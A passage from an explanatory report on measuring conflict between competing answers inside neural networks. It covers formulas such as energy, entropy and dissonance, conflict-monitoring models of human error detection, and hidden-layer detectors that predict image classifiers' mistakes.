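|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.3) | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.0 | 0.30 |
| (0.1, 0.9) | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.8 | 0.23 |
| (0.9, 0.9) | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.0 | 0.90 |

Entropy is the same for two weak rivals as for two strong ones, because dividing by their total removes the difference in strength. The gap is also the same. Energy differs between weak and strong rivals but is the same for Nozari's two pairs.

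Berlyne's product, in the last column, separates all three pairs and puts them in a sensible order, but that order depends on how the researcher calculates the probabilities. With the softmax, the activations (0.1, 0.9) become probabilities of 0.31 and 0.69, their entropy rises to 0.89 bits, and the product is 0.45. The unequal pair now has more conflict than (0.3, 0.3), which stays at 0.30. This is an example of the problem that led Botvinick and colleagues to choose a measure without probabilities.

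Changing the scale of the activations also affects each formula differently. If the activations (0.2, 0.1) double to (0.4, 0.2), energy rises fourfold, from 0.02 to 0.08. Normalised entropy stays at 0.92, and Burgess and Nozari's score falls from 2.30 to 1.61. A layer with larger activations could therefore seem to have more conflict by one formula and less by another. Researchers who compare layers or networks need to put the activations on a common scale first.

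A third rival raises energy and entropy but may leave the gap unchanged. If three candidates have activations (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the third rises to 0.5, energy increases from 0.25 to 0.75 and normalised entropy from 0.63 to 1, but the gap stays at zero. The gap therefore fails Berlyne's criterion that conflict should rise with the number of rivals.

Entropy has the opposite problem when there are many unlikely candidates. For the nearly closed 4 from the start of the report, just over a third of the entropy comes from the eight digits other than 4 and 9. The gap between the top two probabilities, 0.55 and 0.37, ignores those digits. The gap is easier to interpret if the question is whether 4 and 9 are competing, but it would miss a contest among 4, 7 and 9.

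### From a score to a warning

A conflict score needs a threshold before it can serve as a warning. Nozari argues that the score's absolute value matters little and that the signal is useful because it differs between correct and wrong answers. In *To select or to wait?*, Nozari and Hepner apply signal detection theory to the problem. Correct answers and errors each have a distribution of conflict, and the distance between the two distributions is called d′. The threshold, or criterion, determines how much conflict counts as a probable error. Lowering it catches more errors but also flags more correct answers.

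Nozari and Hepner illustrated the difference with 60 people who typed words they heard, without seeing what they had typed, and then said whether they had made an error. Two participants had the same d′ of 1.91, but one detected 55% of errors and wrongly reported 3% of correct answers, while the other detected 37% and wrongly reported fewer than 1%. Across all 60 participants, the correlation between d′ and the criterion was only 0.03. These figures came from people's reports, not measured activations. They support separating the quality of a signal from the threshold, but they don't establish that the signal was conflict.

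When researchers compare two conflict formulas on a classifier, one may catch more mistakes only because its threshold is lower. AUROC avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on any one threshold.

### Conflicting evidence and missing evidence

When entropy is high, the network may have strong evidence for two answers or almost no evidence for any. Subjective logic, a method of reasoning with incomplete evidence, measures these conditions separately. It gives each candidate k an amount of evidence eₖ ≥ 0. For N candidates, S is N plus the total evidence. The *belief* in candidate k is eₖ/S, and the *vacuity*, or lack of evidence, is N/S. The beliefs and the vacuity add up to 1.

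Jøsang, Cho and Chen (2018), in *Uncertainty Characteristics of Subjective Opinions*, added a measure called *dissonance*, which is high when there is strong belief in several candidates at once. It starts from the balance between two beliefs:

balance = 1 − |bᵢ − bⱼ| / (bᵢ + bⱼ)

The balance between two beliefs is 1 when they are equal and 0 when only one of them is above zero. To get the dissonance, we multiply each candidate's belief by its average balance with the other candidates' beliefs, weighting larger beliefs more heavily, and add up the results. With only two candidates, the dissonance is twice the smaller belief.

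Suppose 4 and 9 are the only candidates and each has 1 unit of evidence. Then S is 4, each belief is 0.25, and both vacuity and dissonance are 0.5. If each has 10 units, S is 22 and each belief is about 0.45. Vacuity falls to 0.09 and dissonance rises to 0.91. The usual probability estimate, (eₖ + 1)/S, is 0.5 for each digit in both cases, so the entropy is also the same. With no evidence, the probabilities are still 0.5, but vacuity is 1 and dissonance is 0.

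If we treat the activations in the table as evidence, dissonance is 0.23 for (0.3, 0.3), 0.07 for (0.1, 0.9) and 0.47 for (0.9, 0.9). This order answers Nozari's objection and meets Berlyne's criterion of strength. But an activation isn't necessarily an amount of evidence, and multiplying all the activations by ten would change all three dissonance values.

Dissonance also depends on how many candidates the task allows. If the network chooses among ten digits and has 10 units of evidence each for 4 and 9, S is 30, vacuity is 0.33 and dissonance is 0.67. Splitting the same total evidence evenly among three or more digits instead of two doesn't change the dissonance. For example, 30 units give a dissonance of 0.75 whether they are split evenly between two digits or among three.

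A standard classifier doesn't output amounts of evidence, but Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, trained networks that do. Their training method penalizes evidence for any class other than the label. For an ambiguous digit that could be labeled 4 or 9, this penalty lowers the evidence for both classes during training. It therefore works against the strong, balanced evidence that dissonance is meant to detect, and may make an ambiguous digit look more like an unfamiliar one.

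Researchers have since questioned whether the learned amounts of evidence measure knowledge at all. Shen, Ryu and colleagues analysed a wide class of these methods in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) and found that the uncertainty attributed to lack of knowledge doesn't disappear even with unlimited training data, although it should. They argue that the methods are better understood as detectors of unfamiliar inputs. In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024), Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues conclude that the resulting values are relative, not absolute. A network that outputs 10 units of evidence for the digit 9 has not necessarily learned from the equivalent of 10 examples. Dissonance is calculated from the same amounts, so its value can be misleading even if the formula is sound.

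### Evidence for and against in the last layer

Denoeux (2019), in *Logistic Regression, Neural Networks and Dempster–Shafer Theory*, showed how to separate conflict from ignorance in an ordinary classifier without retraining it. Each unit in the last hidden layer adds to or subtracts from a class's score, and the softmax uses only the total, so contributions of +3 and −3 give the same result as +0.1 and −0.1. Denoeux instead treats the positive and negative contributions as separate pieces of evidence.

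He combines them with *Dempster–Shafer theory*, which divides one unit of belief among sets of possible answers. Each portion is called a *mass*. Mass assigned to the set of all possible answers represents ignorance.

For a choice between 4 and 9, suppose the contributions in favour of 4 add up to w. They give a mass of 1 − e⁻ʷ to 4 and leave the rest uncommitted. The contributions in favour of 9, which add up to v, do the same for 9. Dempster's rule combines the two sources by multiplying their masses. The conflict is the product of the mass on 4 and the mass on 9:

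conflict = (1 − e⁻ʷ)(1 − e⁻ᵛ)

The remaining ignorance is the product of the two uncommitted masses. If w and v are both 0.1, conflict is 0.01 and ignorance is 0.82. If both are 3, conflict is 0.90 and ignorance is about 0.002. The softmax gives the classes 4 and 9 equal probabilities in both cases.

This measure of conflict is a product, like energy, so Nozari's objection applies to it too. Masses of 0.3 and 0.3 produce a conflict of 0.09, and so do masses of 0.1 and 0.9. But the ignorance values are 0.49 and 0.09, so a researcher who reports both conflict and ignorance can tell the cases apart.

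A more serious difficulty is that the network's outputs don't determine the separate pieces of evidence. Each class score includes a constant, which can be divided among the hidden units in many ways. Suppose two hidden units contribute nothing for a given input and the constant is zero. We could assign +3 to one unit and −3 to the other without changing the score, but the conflict would rise from 0 to 0.90. Denoeux resolves this by choosing the division that minimizes the squared weights of evidence over the training set. This avoids adding unnecessary evidence, but it is a convention, and researchers who divide the constant differently can get different conflict values from the same network.

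## How conflict builds up around errors in recurrent networks

The formulas above give the conflict for a single set of activations, but in a recurrent network the activations keep changing after the input arrives, so conflict rises and falls over time. Yeung, Botvinick and Cohen (2004), in *The Neural Basis of Error Detection*, argue that the timing of this rise can reveal an error. Their theory is about hasty errors, in which a person or a network responds before processing enough of the evidence.

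### A correct trial and an error, step by step

The network performs the *flanker task*. A person sees a row of letters and presses one key if the middle letter is H and another if it is S. The letters on each side, called flankers, either match the middle one (HHH) or don't (SHS). People are slower and make more errors when the flankers don't match.

The network has six input units, one for H and one for S in each of three positions, and two response units. Three attention units, one per position, give extra support to the middle letter. Units in the same layer inhibit each other. In each cycle, which represents 16 milliseconds, every unit's activation changes with its inputs and random noise. The network responds as soon as one response unit passes an activation of 0.18. Yeung and colleagues measured conflict as the energy of the two response units, treating negative activations as zero.

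Suppose the letters are SHS, so H is the right answer. On a typical correct trial, the flankers start to activate the S response while the middle letter activates the H response. Both units are active for a few cycles, and conflict rises. Because attention favours the middle letter, the H unit becomes more active than the S unit and inhibits it. When the H unit's activation passes 0.18, it triggers the response. As the network continues to process the letters, the H unit strengthens, and the remaining conflict soon disappears.

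On an error trial, noise adds to the effect of the flankers and pushes the S unit past 0.18 too early, so the network gives the wrong response. It keeps processing the letters, however, and the middle H comes to dominate the input layer. The H response unit then rises, and for a short time both response units are active. Suppose, hypothetically, that the S unit is at 0.20 and the H unit at 0.02 when the network responds. With the network's inhibitory weight of −3, the conflict is 0.012. If both units are at 0.15 five cycles later, the conflict is 0.068. The conflict ends when one unit suppresses the other.

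If the H unit passes 0.18 after the error, the network also gives the right response. It corrected 63% of its errors this way, without a separate step for detecting them. Over 10 runs of 1,000 trials, the difference in conflict between errors and correct responses appeared at about the time of the response and peaked 80 milliseconds later.

### Using late conflict as an alarm

Yeung and colleagues tested an alarm that adds up the conflict after each response and goes off when the total passes a threshold. In a version of the network adjusted to favour accuracy over speed, the alarm at one threshold went off for 75% of errors and 4.5% of correct responses. But correct responses were about ten times as common as errors, so only 62% of the alarms were for errors. In 1,000 trials, the alarm went off for 68 of the 90 errors and 41 of the 910 correct responses.

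The false alarms came from conflict that began before the response and had not fully died away. Waiting six cycles before measuring removed most of them. The alarm then detected 95% of the errors in the accuracy version, and fewer than 3% of alarms were false. In the standard version, which made more errors, it detected 92%, and fewer than 20% of alarms were false. These rates are similar to those in experiments by the psychologist Patrick Rabbitt, where people noticed 80–95% of their errors and 7–9% of their error reports were false.

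All these simulated errors happened because the network responded too early. A person or network that misreads a 4 as a 9 because the top of the 4 is completely closed would probably produce no late conflict, because further processing would only strengthen the activation for 9.

### The error-related negativity

When people make an error in a task like this, electrodes on the scalp pick up a brief negative voltage over the front and middle of the head. This *error-related negativity* begins around the time of the wrong response and peaks within about 100 milliseconds. Yeung and colleagues propose that it reflects the kind of late conflict seen in their network.

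Simulations of the network explain some findings that seem to contradict the theory. For example, the wave is larger after errors with matching flankers than after errors with mismatched ones, although mismatched flankers cause more conflict overall. In the network, this happens because all the letters in HHH support the correct response, so the unit for that response becomes active faster after an error. The wave is also larger when experimenters ask people to favour accuracy over speed. Stronger attention to the middle letter has the same effect in the network.

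Earlier experiments had given conflicting results on whether more forceful errors produce a larger wave. When the network corrected 63% of its errors, forceful errors produced less late conflict, because a very active wrong unit often prevented the right one from rising. When its settings made it correct every error, forceful errors produced more late conflict. The experiments had a similar difference in correction rates, with people correcting about 70% of their errors in one and all of them in the other.

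Yeung and colleagues also tested a new prediction from the network, which is a stronger test than explaining known results. The network predicted that conflict on correct trials should come before the response, so they looked for a wave at that point in 16 students who did the task with arrows instead of letters. The effect of mismatched flankers peaked 88 milliseconds before correct responses, and the error wave peaked 56 milliseconds after wrong ones. This gap of 144 milliseconds matched the simulation exactly, though they had not adjusted the simulation to fit these recordings. The estimated brain sources of the two waves were also close together. But the network's waves lasted too long, and it did not reproduce how much larger the error wave was than the earlier one.

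### Objections and rival explanations

The theory requires the right and wrong responses to be active together, which researchers can check by recording muscle activity in both hands. In 1999, Gehring and Fencsik found that the error wave coincided with activity in the muscles for both responses. In 2001, Coles and colleagues multiplied the peak activity of the two hands, compared errors with correct responses that had the same product, and found that the wave was still larger for errors. Yeung and colleagues replied that the two peaks occur at different times, whereas conflict depends on simultaneous activity. When they matched simulated trials by the same method, late conflict was still larger after errors.

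Burle and colleagues, whose use of energy Nozari criticised, sorted trials by how long the muscle activity for the wrong and right responses overlapped. In their simulations, conflict increased with the overlap, but the recorded wave became smaller. Even if energy is a poor measure of conflict, supporters of the conflict theory need to explain why more overlap goes with a smaller wave.

The *mismatch theory* attributes the wave to a comparison between the response the stimulus requires and the one the person is making. Nozari raises a problem for such monitors in speech. If the right answer is already available in the same form as the response, it is unclear why the speaker didn't produce it. In the flanker task, the right answer may become available too late. The mismatch theory therefore depends on late evidence, as the conflict theory does, but adds a separate comparison.

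According to the *reinforcement learning theory*, the wave occurs when the consequences of an action are worse than expected. Holroyd and Coles supported this theory with an experiment in which one middle letter appeared four times as often as the other. The wave was small in a condition where people made errors on nearly 70% of trials, and large in one where they made errors on fewer than 5%. This fits the theory because the consequences of an error are closer to what people expect when they expect to make one. But the conflict network produced the same pattern without predicting errors, once Yeung and colleagues gave it a bias towards the common letter and its response. Hoffmann and Beste (2015), in *A perspective on neural and cognitive mechanisms of error commission*, note that the two theories are compatible and that researchers have proposed combining them.

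None of the three theories easily explains the small, similar wave that follows correct responses. The conflict network has almost no conflict at that point, and Yeung and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot explain the wave. They cite Coles and colleagues' suggestion that the wave might reflect an assessment of the response's timing or a leftover signal from the stimulus. In *On the Comparison Between the Nc/CRN and the Ne/ERN*, Vidal, Burle and Hasbroucq (2022) reject the stimulus explanation because the wave follows the response at both fast and slow response times.

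The small wave counts against the theories only if it comes from the same process as the error wave, because otherwise they only have to explain the error wave. Vidal and colleagues describe an experiment in which 80% of the responses required the same hand. When the other hand was needed, the wave after correct responses grew and the wave after errors shrank, so that the difference between them was no longer statistically significant. That would make sense if both waves reflected how unexpected an outcome was, as some newer models propose, but it is hard to explain as conflict after an error.

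*Error-Related Brain Activity Indicates Immediate Auto-Cancellation of Action Slips* (Pfister, Foerster and colleagues, 2025) suggests that part of the wave comes from stopping the wrong movement. In a fast letter task, 30 people held the key for an average of 120 milliseconds on errors and 142 milliseconds on the surrounding correct responses. The wave was larger for short wrong presses than for long ones (−4.18 against −1.16 microvolts), and it peaked 23 milliseconds earlier.

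They then used a statistical method to separate brain activity tied to the key press from activity tied to the release. Both kinds of activity showed a wave on errors. To test whether conflict could explain this, they simulated 34 sets of 1,248 trials with a version of Yeung and colleagues' network. The simulation counted a key as released when the winning unit's activation fell back below 0.18. The simulated conflict produced a wave at the press but none at the release.

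The network also predicts the short presses, because the correct unit's rising activity inhibits the wrong unit and ends its response sooner, so short presses alone don't count against the conflict theory. The objection is based on the wave at the release, and the simulation tested only one way of representing a release. Conflict could still explain the part of the wave tied to the press.

These disputes are about what the brain wave measures. Even if it doesn't measure conflict, the simulated network still shows late conflict after hasty errors.

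### Traces of the right answer in an object recogniser

The flanker network has about a dozen units and preset weights. In *Characterising representation dynamics in recurrent neural networks for object recognition*, Thorat, Doerig and Kietzmann (2023) looked for signs of the right answer in much larger networks trained on photographs. These networks sorted small colour images into 100 classes, processing each image for ten steps and giving an answer at every step. The main network's best accuracy on test images was 53%.

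The weights leading to each output unit define a direction in the last hidden layer, and an activation pattern that points more closely in that direction tends to get a higher score for the class. Suppose the network currently labels a picture of a cat as a dog. Thorat and colleagues measured how closely its pattern pointed in the cat direction and compared this with the directions for the true classes of other images mislabelled as dogs. On average, patterns were closer to the direction for their own true class. The patterns therefore carried some information about the correct class before the network switched to it.

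Mislabelled images also had weaker patterns, which pointed less closely in the direction of the winning class. In these networks, weakening a whole pattern brings the scores closer together without changing which class wins. With two classes, for example, halving scores of 4 and 2 lowers the winner's softmax probability from 0.88 to 0.73. Softmax confidence may therefore already reflect some of this difference.

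The recurrent network's patterns moved about as far at each step whether its current label was right or wrong, but the mislabelled ones were closer to a boundary between classes and so could cross it more easily. The strength of the patterns in two networks without feedback also predicted how soon the recurrent network would label an image correctly. A doubtful answer could therefore be detected after a single pass, and recurrence gave the network a chance to change it.

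Thorat and colleagues analysed only images that the network eventually labelled correctly and kept labelling correctly. For images it never gets right, the network's activity may contain no trace of the true class. The researchers also needed the true labels to find the trace, and those labels would not be available to an alarm in actual use.

### Keeping the target separate from its neighbours

In the flanker network, a distractor interferes by activating the wrong response. In *An image-computable model of speeded decision-making*, Jaffe, Santiago-Reyes and colleagues (2024) studied what determines how much a distractor interferes when a network takes the image itself as input. They used data from 75 people who had played an online game in which the player indicates the direction of a central bird and ignores the birds around it. There are four possible directions, and the birds appear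 in different places and arrangements.

A separate image network was trained on each person's choices and response times, with 5,000 of the 25,000 trials kept for testing. The network turns each picture into four rates at which evidence builds up, one per direction, and the first total to reach a threshold determines the response. The loss of accuracy caused by mismatched flankers correlated at 0.92 between people and their models, and the delay in response times correlated at 0.77.

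Jaffe and colleagues expected more interference in models whose hidden layers contained more information about the flankers, but with one exception they found no such relationship. They then measured how much the directions in activation space that represent the target overlap with those that represent the flankers, from 0 for completely separate to 1 for completely parallel. From the fourth layer onwards, flankers reduced accuracy less in models with less overlap. Overlap was not significantly related to the delay in response times.

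A network can therefore represent a distractor clearly without being misled by it, as long as the distractor's activity stays out of the directions that determine the answer. A conflict score that counts all the flanker activity in a layer would not separate activity in those directions from the rest. The evidence is a correlation across 75 models, so it doesn't prove that overlap causes the errors. But networks of the same design that learned only to give the right answer fit the pattern, since they had less overlap and lost no accuracy to the flankers.

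The models did not reproduce the timing of people's errors. When the flankers did not match the target, people were less accurate on fast trials, while the models were less accurate on slow ones. Jaffe and colleagues suspect this is because their image network has no recurrence, so its representation of the picture cannot change during a trial. In Yeung and colleagues' network, fast errors occur because the flankers can trigger a response before attention takes effect.

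### Recalling the wrong item

In a common memory experiment, a person sees two coloured items, waits, and then reports the colour of the item at a cued location. Sometimes the person makes a *swap error* and reports the other item's colour. This could happen because the person remembers the colours in the wrong locations, or because they select the wrong item after the cue.

Radmard, Bays and Lengyel (2025), in *Setting Up for Failure*, trained recurrent networks to make swap errors to trace the cause. There are too few human responses to train such a network, so they generated artificial ones from a statistical model, adjusted by hand to match known patterns of human error. In one version, swaps were more common when the items were close together. Networks trained only to answer correctly did not make swap errors, even when the researchers added noise or moved the items closer together.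 Removing the noise from a network trained to make swaps restored correct recall.

To find out when the errors arose, Radmard and colleagues trained simple decoders on trials without swaps and applied them to trials with swaps. The results suggested that the errors arose after the cue and were not caused by faulty storage. An earlier study had reached the same conclusion using recordings from monkeys.

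The networks also resembled the monkeys' brains in how they arranged the two colours. Before the cue, the activity for each item's colour varied within its own plane, and the two planes were roughly perpendicular. After the cue, the planes became parallel. Networks trained to make swaps at about the monkeys' rate of 5–10% reproduced this change, while those trained only for accuracy did so less fully. In networks that used location as the cue, the planes were already more parallel before the cue when the items were close together. Radmard and colleagues therefore predict that swaps are more common when the two colours' representations are more closely aligned before the cue. Experimenters have not yet tested this prediction.

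The final activity pattern may reveal little about whether the network has made a swap, meaning it recalled the wrong item. When one item was always purple, the activity formed two rings, one for recalling the purple item and one for recalling the other. Recalling the purple item by mistake put the activity on the same ring as recalling it correctly, so an observer would also need to know which item was cued to tell whether the answer was wrong.

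### Networks that answer in one pass

An ordinary image classifier computes each layer once and then gives its answer. If it labels our nearly closed 4 as a 9, no further evidence arrives to strengthen the 4, and running the same image through again would produce the same pattern. The classifier therefore cannot show the late conflict that Yeung and colleagues used to detect errors. A language model, by contrast, can continue writing and may correct itself.

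Recurrence alone doesn't solve this problem. Radmard and colleagues' networks kept changing after the cue but received no new information about which item to recall. Human error correction also depends on continued access to evidence. Rabbitt and Vyas found in 1981 that people corrected more of their errors when the stimulus stayed visible longer.

A one-pass classifier can still contain conflict when it answers, and Thorat and colleagues' results suggest that signs of a doubtful answer may already be present then. But in the flanker network, conflict before the response also occurs on correct trials, especially slow ones. The theory of late conflict does not predict that this earlier conflict would separate a classifier's right answers from its wrong ones.

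## Whether internal conflict predicts mistakes in image classifiers

Conflict in a classifier's hidden layers might still distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, even if no theory predicts that it should. Researchers have built several detectors that check the hidden layers for signs of trouble. These detectors have to outperform ranking answers by softmax confidence, which takes almost no extra computation and treats the least confident answers as the most likely mistakes. Most hidden-layer detectors also respond to unfamiliar images, so a warning doesn't necessarily mean that two known classes are competing.

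### How many alarms are right

Suppose an alarm flags 70% of a classifier's errors and 30% of its correct answers. These rates are invented but not unusually bad. If the classifier is wrong on 5% of images, it gives 50 wrong answers and 950 correct ones per 1,000 images. The alarm flags 35 of the wrong answers and 285 of the correct ones, so only about 11% of the 320 flagged answers are wrong.

The alarm is still somewhat informative, because only 15 of the 680 images without an alarm are errors, or 2.2%, compared with 5% of all images. But finding the 35 errors among the flagged images requires rechecking almost a third of the collection. For half of the alarms to be right, only 35 of the 950 correct answers could set one off, or just under 4%. The share of alarms that are right also depends on the classifier's accuracy. With an error rate of 20%, the same alarm would be right about 37%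 of the time.

AUROC doesn't reflect this problem because it doesn't depend on how common errors are, so some researchers also report the area under the *precision-recall curve*. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, recall is the share of errors that trigger an alarm, and the curve shows the precision at each level of recall. Random guessing gives an area roughly equal to the error rate, which is 0.05 for this classifier.

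### Labels of the most similar training images

In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) found the k training images whose activation patterns were most similar to a new image's at each layer (they used k = 75). For each possible label, they then counted how many of these neighbours across all layers had a different label.

A network with four layers gives 300 neighbours. If 180 of the neighbours of our nearly closed 4 are 4s and 120 are 9s, then 120 count against the label 4 and 180 count against the label 9. To judge whether these counts are high, the method takes 750 held-out images and counts how many neighbours of each one disagree with its true label. If 15 of the images have a count of at least 120, the label 4 scores 15/750, or 0.02. If 3 have a count of at least 180, the label 9 scores 3/750, or 0.004. The method returns 4, the label with the higher score, and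 that score is the answer's *credibility*.

Low credibility doesn't always indicate rivalry. The 120 neighbours that are not 4s could all be 9s, or 15 each of eight different digits, and the credibility would be 0.02 either way. The runner-up's score would help tell these cases apart, but Papernot and McDaniel found that the runner-up had little support for most images, and they concentrated on credibility.

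In plots of accuracy against each score on ordinary test images, softmax confidence seemed at first to follow accuracy more closely than credibility did. But nearly all softmax values were above 0.8, whereas credibility was more spread out on difficult images. The advantage of credibility was clearer on distorted images and on classes absent from training, where credibility stayed below 10% while softmax confidence was between 20% and 50%. In these 2018 networks, the method was therefore mainly good at detecting a lack of support from the training data.

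Papernot and McDaniel argue that whenever a network makes a mistake, one of its layers must have moved the image from the right class towards the wrong one, because the image started in the right class. That is reasonable for a subtly altered 4 that still looks like a 4. It is less convincing for a 4 with a closed top, because its pixels may already be closest to those of 9s. Its nearest training images could then agree on 9 from the first layer onwards. Mislabelled training images could cause the opposite problem by introducing conflicting labels among the neighbours of an unambiguous image.

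*A Framework for Uncertainty Quantification Based on Nearest Neighbors Across Layers* (Font, Jorro-Aragoneses and Alaíz, 2025) uses the neighbours' labels to measure something closer to competition between known classes. *Layer Uncertainty* is the entropy of the labels in each layer, and *Decision Change* records whether the most common label changes from one layer to the next. In one example, the five nearest training digits are labelled 8, 4, 8, 8 and 9 in the first layer and 9, 9, 9, 9 and 7 in the last, so the entropy falls from 1.37 to 0.72 bits and the most common label changes from 8 to 9.

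They tested both measures with a small network on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles. For each measure, they trained a simple model to predict errors from that measure's values at every layer, then tested the model on 2,000 images.

| Score | AUROC, digits | Precision-recall area, digits | AUROC, photographs | Precision-recall area, photographs |
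|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.900 | 0.340 | 0.713 | 0.555 |
| Decision Change | 0.837 | 0.251 | 0.711 | 0.557 |
| Layer Uncertainty | 0.926 | 0.248 | 0.723 | 0.564 |
| Both new measures | 0.928 | 0.268 | 0.735 | 0.576 |
| All three | 0.929 | 0.279 | 0.738 | 0.580 |

Font and colleagues write that combining their measures improves both AUROC and the precision-recall area for errors on digits, but their results show the precision-recall area falling from 0.340 to 0.268. The network mislabelled only 1.61% of digits, or about 32 in the test, so differences of two or three points in AUROC may be due to chance.

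On photographs, where the test contained almost 800 errors, the new measures together beat softmax confidence only slightly on both criteria. The comparison also favors the new measures, because each contributes a value for every layer to a model trained on known errors, while softmax confidence contributes a single number.

### Patterns that fit the chosen class

A detector can also check whether the evidence develops through the layers as it usually does for the chosen class. MACS, which Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025) present in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples, Adversarial Attacks*, compresses the activations in each layer and sorts them into groups of similar patterns. It uses the labels of the training images in each group to estimate how probable each class is. The estimates from all the layers form a map, which MACS compares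 with the usual map for the class that the network chose.

The usual map for the digit 4 already includes any overlap with 9 that clear 4s show, so MACS doesn't penalise a new 4 for it. But the score measures only how closely a new image's map matches the usual one, so it can't distinguish a mismatch caused by one strong rival class from one caused by weak evidence for many classes.

Capelli and colleagues tested MACS on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. MACS had a lower AUROC for finding errors than softmax confidence, with 0.83 against 0.87 on VGG16, an older design, and 0.87 against 0.90 on a vision transformer, a more recent type of network. MACS did slightly better than softmax when they set the threshold so that only 5% of correct answers were flagged as errors. It then caught 37% of VGG16's errors and 45% of the transformer's, while softmax caught 35% and 43%.

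VGG16 mislabelled 23% of the images, so about 69% of the images MACS flagged at that threshold would be mislabelled. If the classifier had an error rate of 5% and MACS still caught 37% of the errors, only about 28% of the flagged images would be mislabelled. MACS had a much larger advantage over softmax confidence on some images that attackers had altered to produce confident mistakes, where softmax confidence was little better than guessing.

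*Total activation classifiers* impose a pattern on each class instead of looking for its usual one. In *Monitor your models with Total Activation Classifiers*, Monteiro, Rodríguez and colleagues give each class a fixed on/off code for every layer before training, and make the codes as different from each other as possible. Added components combine each layer's units into a smaller number of groups, and training makes the groups' activity match the code for the image's label. For a new image, the distance between the groups' activity and the nearest code serves as a measure of confidence.

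As with the unique codes discussed earlier, the confidence score can't distinguish conflict from a lack of evidence, because an image can be equally far from the codes for 4 and 9 whether it activates both or neither. A researcher who knows the codes could measure how active each one is separately, which would make these networks convenient for studying conflict.

*Constraining Low-level Representations to Define Effective Confidence Scores* claims that this method is at least as good as the best confidence scores from existing models and improves results when a network is allowed to decline to answer. Monteiro and colleagues' histograms don't test these claims, because they compare clean CIFAR-10 images with altered ones rather than right answers with wrong ones. In every layer, the clean images match their codes more closely than the altered images do.

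When codes are as different as possible, the codes for 4 and 9 are no more alike than those for 4 and 1. Monteiro and colleagues suggest learning the codes from data instead, so that similar classes would have similar codes.

### Unusual combinations and unusual values

Myllyaho, Nurminen and Mikkonen (2022), in *Node co-activations as a means of error detection*, looked for pairs of units that a new image activates together but that were rarely active together in training. For each pair, they calculated how often the second unit was active among the training images that activated the first. If unit A was active for 1,000 images and unit B for 8 of those, the rate is 0.8%. If B was active for only 40 images in total, the rate in the other direction is 20%. For each new image, they then counted how many of the rates between its active units were below 5%, 1% or 0.1%.

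Four networks were trained on pictures of clothing, each with one of the ten classes left out. The table gives the counts below the 5% threshold for a network trained without ankle boots.

| Images | Number | Median count | Mean count | Highest count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 8,265 | 9,380 | 39,026 | 739,477 |
| Wrong answers | 735 | 13,811 | 40,490 | 688,498 |
| Ankle boots | 1,000 | 85,318 | 115,803 | 494,998 |

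All the differences between the groups are statistically significant, but with this many images even small differences can be. The mean count is less than 4% higher for wrong answers than for correct ones, and the highest count came from a correct answer. Myllyaho and colleagues conclude that the counts are promising as a sign that the incoming data have changed, but may not be enough to catch individual mistakes.

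One possible reason is that common confusions don't produce rare combinations of active units. When Myllyaho and colleagues left out shirts instead of ankle boots, a network of the same design reached 95.6% accuracy on the other nine classes, up from 91.8%. Shirts therefore seem to be involved in many of the mistakes. The network trained without ankle boots had seen 6,000 shirts in training, and some of them presumably looked like coats or T-shirts. If so, units for shirts and coats were often active together in training, and the method would treat the most common kind of conflict as normal.

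*Neuron activation coverage*, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024 to detect unfamiliar images, checks units one at a time. It combines each unit's activation with a measure of how strongly the unit affects the output, and records how common the result is among familiar inputs. The final score averages these values within each layer and adds up the layers. Because the method detects unusual values in individual units rather than conflict between units, an image that activated both the units for 4 and the units for 9 at ordinary strengths could seem familiar, even if the combination was strange.

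*Revisiting Neural Activation Coverage for Uncertainty Estimation* (Franke, Förster and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to networks that predict a quantity from a table of data. It compared coverage with an ensemble of ten networks and with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network repeatedly while randomly switching off some of its units. Coverage had the strongest correlation with artificially shifted data in six of ten datasets, but the weakest correlation with the size of errors on ordinary data in seven of ten. Image classifiers may behave differently, but these results show that a score can do well at detecting unfamiliar inputs and still do poorly at predicting errors.

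*Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) combined selected intermediate layers with the last layer of image networks. This raised AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images similar to known classes by more than 7.5 points over a last-layer method. The same caution applies here, because detecting unfamiliar images is a different problem from predicting a classifier's mistakes on the classes it was trained to recognise.

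### Influences that cancel each other

*Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (Dejl, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines two sets of features as conflicting if one at least partly reverses the other's effect on an output. The conflict is between influences on an output, not between answers. In the paper's example, a unit in a medical network estimates the risk of a heart attack. Chest pain adds 0.9 to the unit's input, but pain that gets worse with breathing subtracts 1. The unit outputs zero, just as it would if the patient had neither symptom.

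CAFE follows positive and negative influences through the network separately, and its conflict score is the smaller of the two totals. If the positive influences on an answer add up to 5 and the negative ones to 4, the score is 4. If the totals are 1 and 0, the score is 0, although the difference is 1 in both cases. Denoeux separated evidence in a similar way in the last layer, whereas CAFE can start from the input. A high score doesn't require a second candidate answer. For example, an oddly thick stroke could count against the digit 4 without counting in favour of any other digit.

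Cancellation of this kind is also very common. Dejl and colleagues found that in networks trained on tables of data, an average of 49% of the units in simple layered networks and 30% in transformers were in conflict. Conflict alone therefore can't be a useful warning of a mistake, so a detector would have to look for more conflict than usual.

CAFE's image experiments measured how conflict changes when the data shifts, not whether conflict predicts errors. Dejl and colleagues trained networks on pairs of digits, one above the other, where both digits helped to predict the label. They then replaced the lower digit with either a picture of clothing or a random digit. Both changes reduced the network's highest raw score by a similar amount, but only the random digits tended to increase conflict.

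In this test, CAFE could distinguish contradictory evidence from unfamiliar evidence, which few of the other detectors are designed to do. But Dejl and colleagues built the contradiction into the images and compared whole sets of images. They did not test whether, within a set, conflict was higher for wrong answers than for right ones, and they describe this part of their work as largely exploratory.

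### Pairs of classes that a network confuses

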